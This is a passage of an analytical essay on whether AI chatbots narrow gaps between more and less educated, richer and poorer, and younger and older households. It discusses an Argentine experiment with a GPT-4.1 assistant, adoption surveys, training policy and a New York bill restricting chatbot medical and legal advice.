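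The researchers recruited 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 in Argentina in late 2025. The 520 in the lower-education group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree. The other 654 had completed more than half. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store. They had to study a short report, find the cause of the problem and write back with a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

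Without AI, the higher-education group scored 0.548 standard deviations above the lower-education group. Access to AI raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the lower-education group and 0.834 in the higher-education group, so the gap shrank by three-quarters, to 0.139. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. The language model that graded the answers might have favored machine-written prose, but two economics students who didn't know who had access to AI graded a tenth of the answers by hand, and their marks corresponded closely to the model's.

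The household study is about time, however, and the experiment found no narrowing of the time gap between education groups. With the assistant, lower-education participants finished 0.96 minutes (9%) sooner and higher-education participants finished 1.51 minutes (about 15%) sooner, though the difference between these savings could be chance. AI seems to have helped less educated people mainly through better answers, and browsing records couldn't detect that improvement.

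After the task, all participants answered questions about it without AI. Lower-education participants who had had access to AI during the task scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, which suggests they hadn't simply handed the work over to it. They still scored 0.200 standard deviations lower than higher-education participants who had also had access.

Among people who asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who spent a long time on the task did far better on these questions than those who finished quickly, although both groups had submitted equally good answers. People chose how much effort to make, so this comparison isn't experimental, but the Chinese homework study found a similar pattern.

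The experiment was also easier for inexperienced users than most household tasks would be. The researchers had already loaded the report into the assistant, offered a short tutorial and paid for good answers. At home, a parent with a confusing tax letter has to decide what to ask and which facts to supply. Education seems to help with this. In the chat logs, more educated participants wrote more specific opening prompts and gave more detailed instructions, while less educated ones were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the assistant's text unchanged.

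Other studies have found that AI widens gaps. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment in which an AI business adviser helped stronger Kenyan entrepreneurs and hurt weaker ones. They also cite a university debating competition where more able debaters benefited more from AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that the gap between students with high and low grades didn't widen, but that beginners gained much more from AI if they were good at interacting with it.

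*No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023) reports an earlier experiment with a representative sample of working-age people in the UK. Despite the paper's title, the experiment provides little evidence about education gaps. Cruces and colleagues note that participants' performance without AI didn't differ by education, so there was no gap for AI to narrow. Whether a technology reduces inequality can also depend on which gap one measures. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, point to evidence that computers increased inequality by education but reduced it by cognitive ability.

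Lichtinger warns in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that such experiments mostly capture AI helping workers and reveal less about AI replacing them. This objection is weaker at home, because a family keeps the benefit when a machine takes over its chores, whereas a worker may lose a job to one.

### How adoption and gains combine

The Argentine results allow a rough estimate of how unequal adoption affects the overall gap. The next table is based on the assumptions that everyone given access in the experiment used it and that every user gains the average for their education group. The adoption rates in the third row come from NORC's surveys of personal AI use in late 2025, for Americans with a bachelor's degree and those with a high school education or less.

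| Who uses AI | Gap in scores, standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.55 |
| Only the more educated group | 1.38 |
| 78% of the more educated and 50% of the less educated | 0.58 |
| Everyone | 0.14 |

At American adoption rates, AI would leave the gap about the same size, even though it helps less educated users more. For the gap to narrow, less educated people would have to adopt AI at more than about two-thirds the rate of more educated people (0.834 ÷ 1.242 ≈ 0.67). In NORC's figures, the ratio was 64%.

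Writing a business email in Argentina is too different from doing household chores in the United States for the exact break-even point to mean much. Still, the example shows how a tool can narrow gaps among its users without narrowing them in the population. Differences in how often people use AI may matter even more. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites a poll of American and British workers in which more than 60% of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners.

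### Why some people don't use chatbots

Older and poorer households may have less use for a chatbot, but that seems to explain little of the adoption gap. In the November 2025 version of the study, Blank and colleagues tested this explanation with an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a standard way to divide a gap between two groups into parts. Differences in exposure and differences in how groups responded to the same exposure together explained only 2% to 8% of the income gap in having ever used ChatGPT, and 3% to 13% of the age gap.

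The March figures support the same conclusion. Average exposure was 11.2% in high-income households and 10.0% in low-income ones. Given the estimated effect of exposure on adoption, this difference explains only about 0.2 points of the 7-percentage-point adoption gap between them at the end of 2024.

In the November version, a given amount of exposure raised adoption among older households by only half as much as among younger ones, while the response didn't differ significantly by income. Something other than the mix of websites people visit must therefore explain most of both the age gap and the income gap.

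Exposure is a rough measure of need, though, because it is a share of browsing time. A share of 10% is six minutes for someone who browses for an hour and 30 minutes for someone who browses for five hours. In the study's own model, the amount of time matters. A household adopts ChatGPT if

δ × z ≥ c

z is the time a household would otherwise spend on productive browsing, δ is the proportional gain in efficiency, and c is the time needed to learn the tool. The rule is an approximation for small gains.

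Suppose ChatGPT makes people 10% more efficient and takes three hours to learn. A parent who spends five hours a week on online chores saves about half an hour a week and recovers the three hours in six weeks. A retired man who spends 20 minutes a week on them saves two minutes, so he would need 90 weeks and could reasonably decide not to learn it.

The authors tend to see low adoption as a problem for policy to solve. According to Stanford's article, they reason that people already know about ChatGPT, so slow adoption by older and lower-income people suggests that policies are needed to help them. In Augmented Returns, Schubert writes that the lack of convergence might point to "more fundamental barriers to adoption." They are probably right that more publicity wouldn't achieve much, but people who know about a product and don't use it may not want it.

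In *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked the 51% of American adults who never use chatbots which of five possible reasons applied to them. Respondents could choose more than one.

| Reason | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust the accuracy | 45% | 76% |
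| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

Lack of skill is an obstacle, but not the most common one. The 29% who call it a major reason amount to about 15% of all adults. Lack of interest is harder to interpret, because an uninterested person may have few tasks for a chatbot or may never have seen what it can do. In the Argentine experiment, 62% of participants without AI wanted to see the assistant afterward, and the share was almost the same in both education groups. That suggests some untapped curiosity, though the participants were all under 46 and had signed up for online surveys.

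Cost seems to keep few people from using AI. In Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report*, only 3% of non-users said AI was too expensive, while 37% said they didn't trust AI products, 26% mentioned privacy and 17% said they didn't know how to use the tools.

A lack of computers also cannot explain the gap in the browsing study, since every household in it had one. Access to devices may matter more in the wider population. Cruces and colleagues found it slightly harder to recruit less educated participants because the task required a personal computer.

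A lack of skills came up more often in Italy. For *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, including 373 who didn't use chatbots, and report that 40% cited a lack of competence as a key obstacle. They recruited volunteers, largely online, and almost 70% of the sample were graduates, so the survey may have missed many people with the weakest digital skills.

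Researchers disagree about how many non-users would change their minds. Verasight calls distrust and the lack of a clear need "fixable problems." Kaye (2026), in *Taking no seriously*, surveyed 100 non-users for the AI company Inflection and argues that most are not future customers. Pew's larger survey gives Kaye some support, since 40% of non-users said they were not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next year.

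Some non-users have sensible reasons for avoiding chatbots. Chatbots make mistakes, and a person may not want to type health or money worries into a company's website. Others may not realize they would benefit. The survey figures combine non-users of all ages and incomes, so they can't show which reasons account for the gaps between groups.

### Training and free licenses

Blank and colleagues recommend technology literacy efforts, training or subsidies for groups with low adoption, such as older households. Schubert suggests free training or free licenses for the most advanced chatbots. The study doesn't test any of these measures.

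Free licenses would probably do little to raise adoption, since few non-users mention cost and basic versions are already free. They could still reduce inequality among users, because higher-income households are more likely to pay for better models.

Help with getting started looks more promising. Before the Argentine experiment, 68% of the lower-education group and 77% of the higher-education group had used AI. During the task, 81% and 86% of those offered the assistant used it. Past use and use during one task are different measures, but the gap was smaller when participants offered the assistant had it on the screen, along with a tutorial and a financial reason to do well. About one in six of them still didn't use it.

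Evidence from workplaces also suggests that encouragement helps. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to employment records. They found that employers' investments in chatbots, including encouragement and training, raised adoption and narrowed the gaps between demographic groups. But the economic effects were minimal, so higher adoption doesn't guarantee large gains. Most people also have nobody at home to provide the encouragement and training that an employer can, although a library or community center might offer some of it.

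What people learn about AI may matter as much as whether they start using it. Savoldi and colleagues found that previous AI training was the main predictor of using chatbots to learn, create content or find ideas, but not of using them for companionship or to look up information. The training may not have caused the difference, since people who already planned to use AI seriously may have sought it out. But together with the student study, in which beginners needed skill to benefit, the finding suggests that courses should teach people to ask good questions and check the answers.

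None of these studies tests a program for older people. Cruces and colleagues included nobody over 45, and Humlum and Vestergaard studied people in work. Their results may not apply to a retired person with no boss to encourage them and fewer tasks that require a computer. A useful trial would offer training to a random half of a group of people over 65 and follow everyone for a year. It should record how quickly and correctly participants complete chores, since counting logins would measure only adoption.

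Even a program that succeeds in widening adoption might not spread the gains as widely. In the study's model, if the tool is equally easy for everyone to learn, the people with the most to gain adopt first, so those a program persuades would gain less, on average, than existing users. The exception would be people who have plenty of suitable tasks but lack the skill or confidence to start, and a program would do the most good by finding them.

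### Limits on chatbot advice

Schubert also argues that regulation could reduce the benefits of AI to households. His example in Augmented Returns is S7263, a New York State Senate bill that was recent when he wrote. He says it would bar chatbots from providing some of the information that licensed professionals provide, such as medical or legal advice. He describes the bill as an attempt to protect workers whose jobs AI may displace, to the detriment of consumers.

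His argument is strongest for poorer households. If a chatbot refuses to explain an eviction notice, a family that can afford a lawyer loses little, but a poorer family may have only a search engine or a friend's opinion to rely on.

Such a rule may also be meant to protect clients, not only jobs. Clients often can't tell good medical or legal advice from bad, which is one reason to license the people who give it. A confident wrong answer about a drug dose can do lasting harm. Savoldi and colleagues point out that chatbot errors can be serious for users who lack the skills to detect them. Some of those users are the people wider access should help.

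The browsing study can't settle this disagreement. Its efficiency estimate covers all productive browsing, and none of the 30 websites that stood out around ChatGPT use mainly offers medical or legal advice to the public. According to Pew Research Center (2026), at most a quarter of American adults use chatbots for medical advice, so banning chatbots from giving it would directly affect a minority.

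To judge such a ban, we would need to know whether people make better decisions about a symptom or a contract with a chatbot than with the sources they would otherwise use. Time saved online doesn't measure this. A narrower rule might preserve much of the benefit, for example by allowing chatbots to explain a contract in general terms but making companies liable if they present a chatbot as a lawyer.
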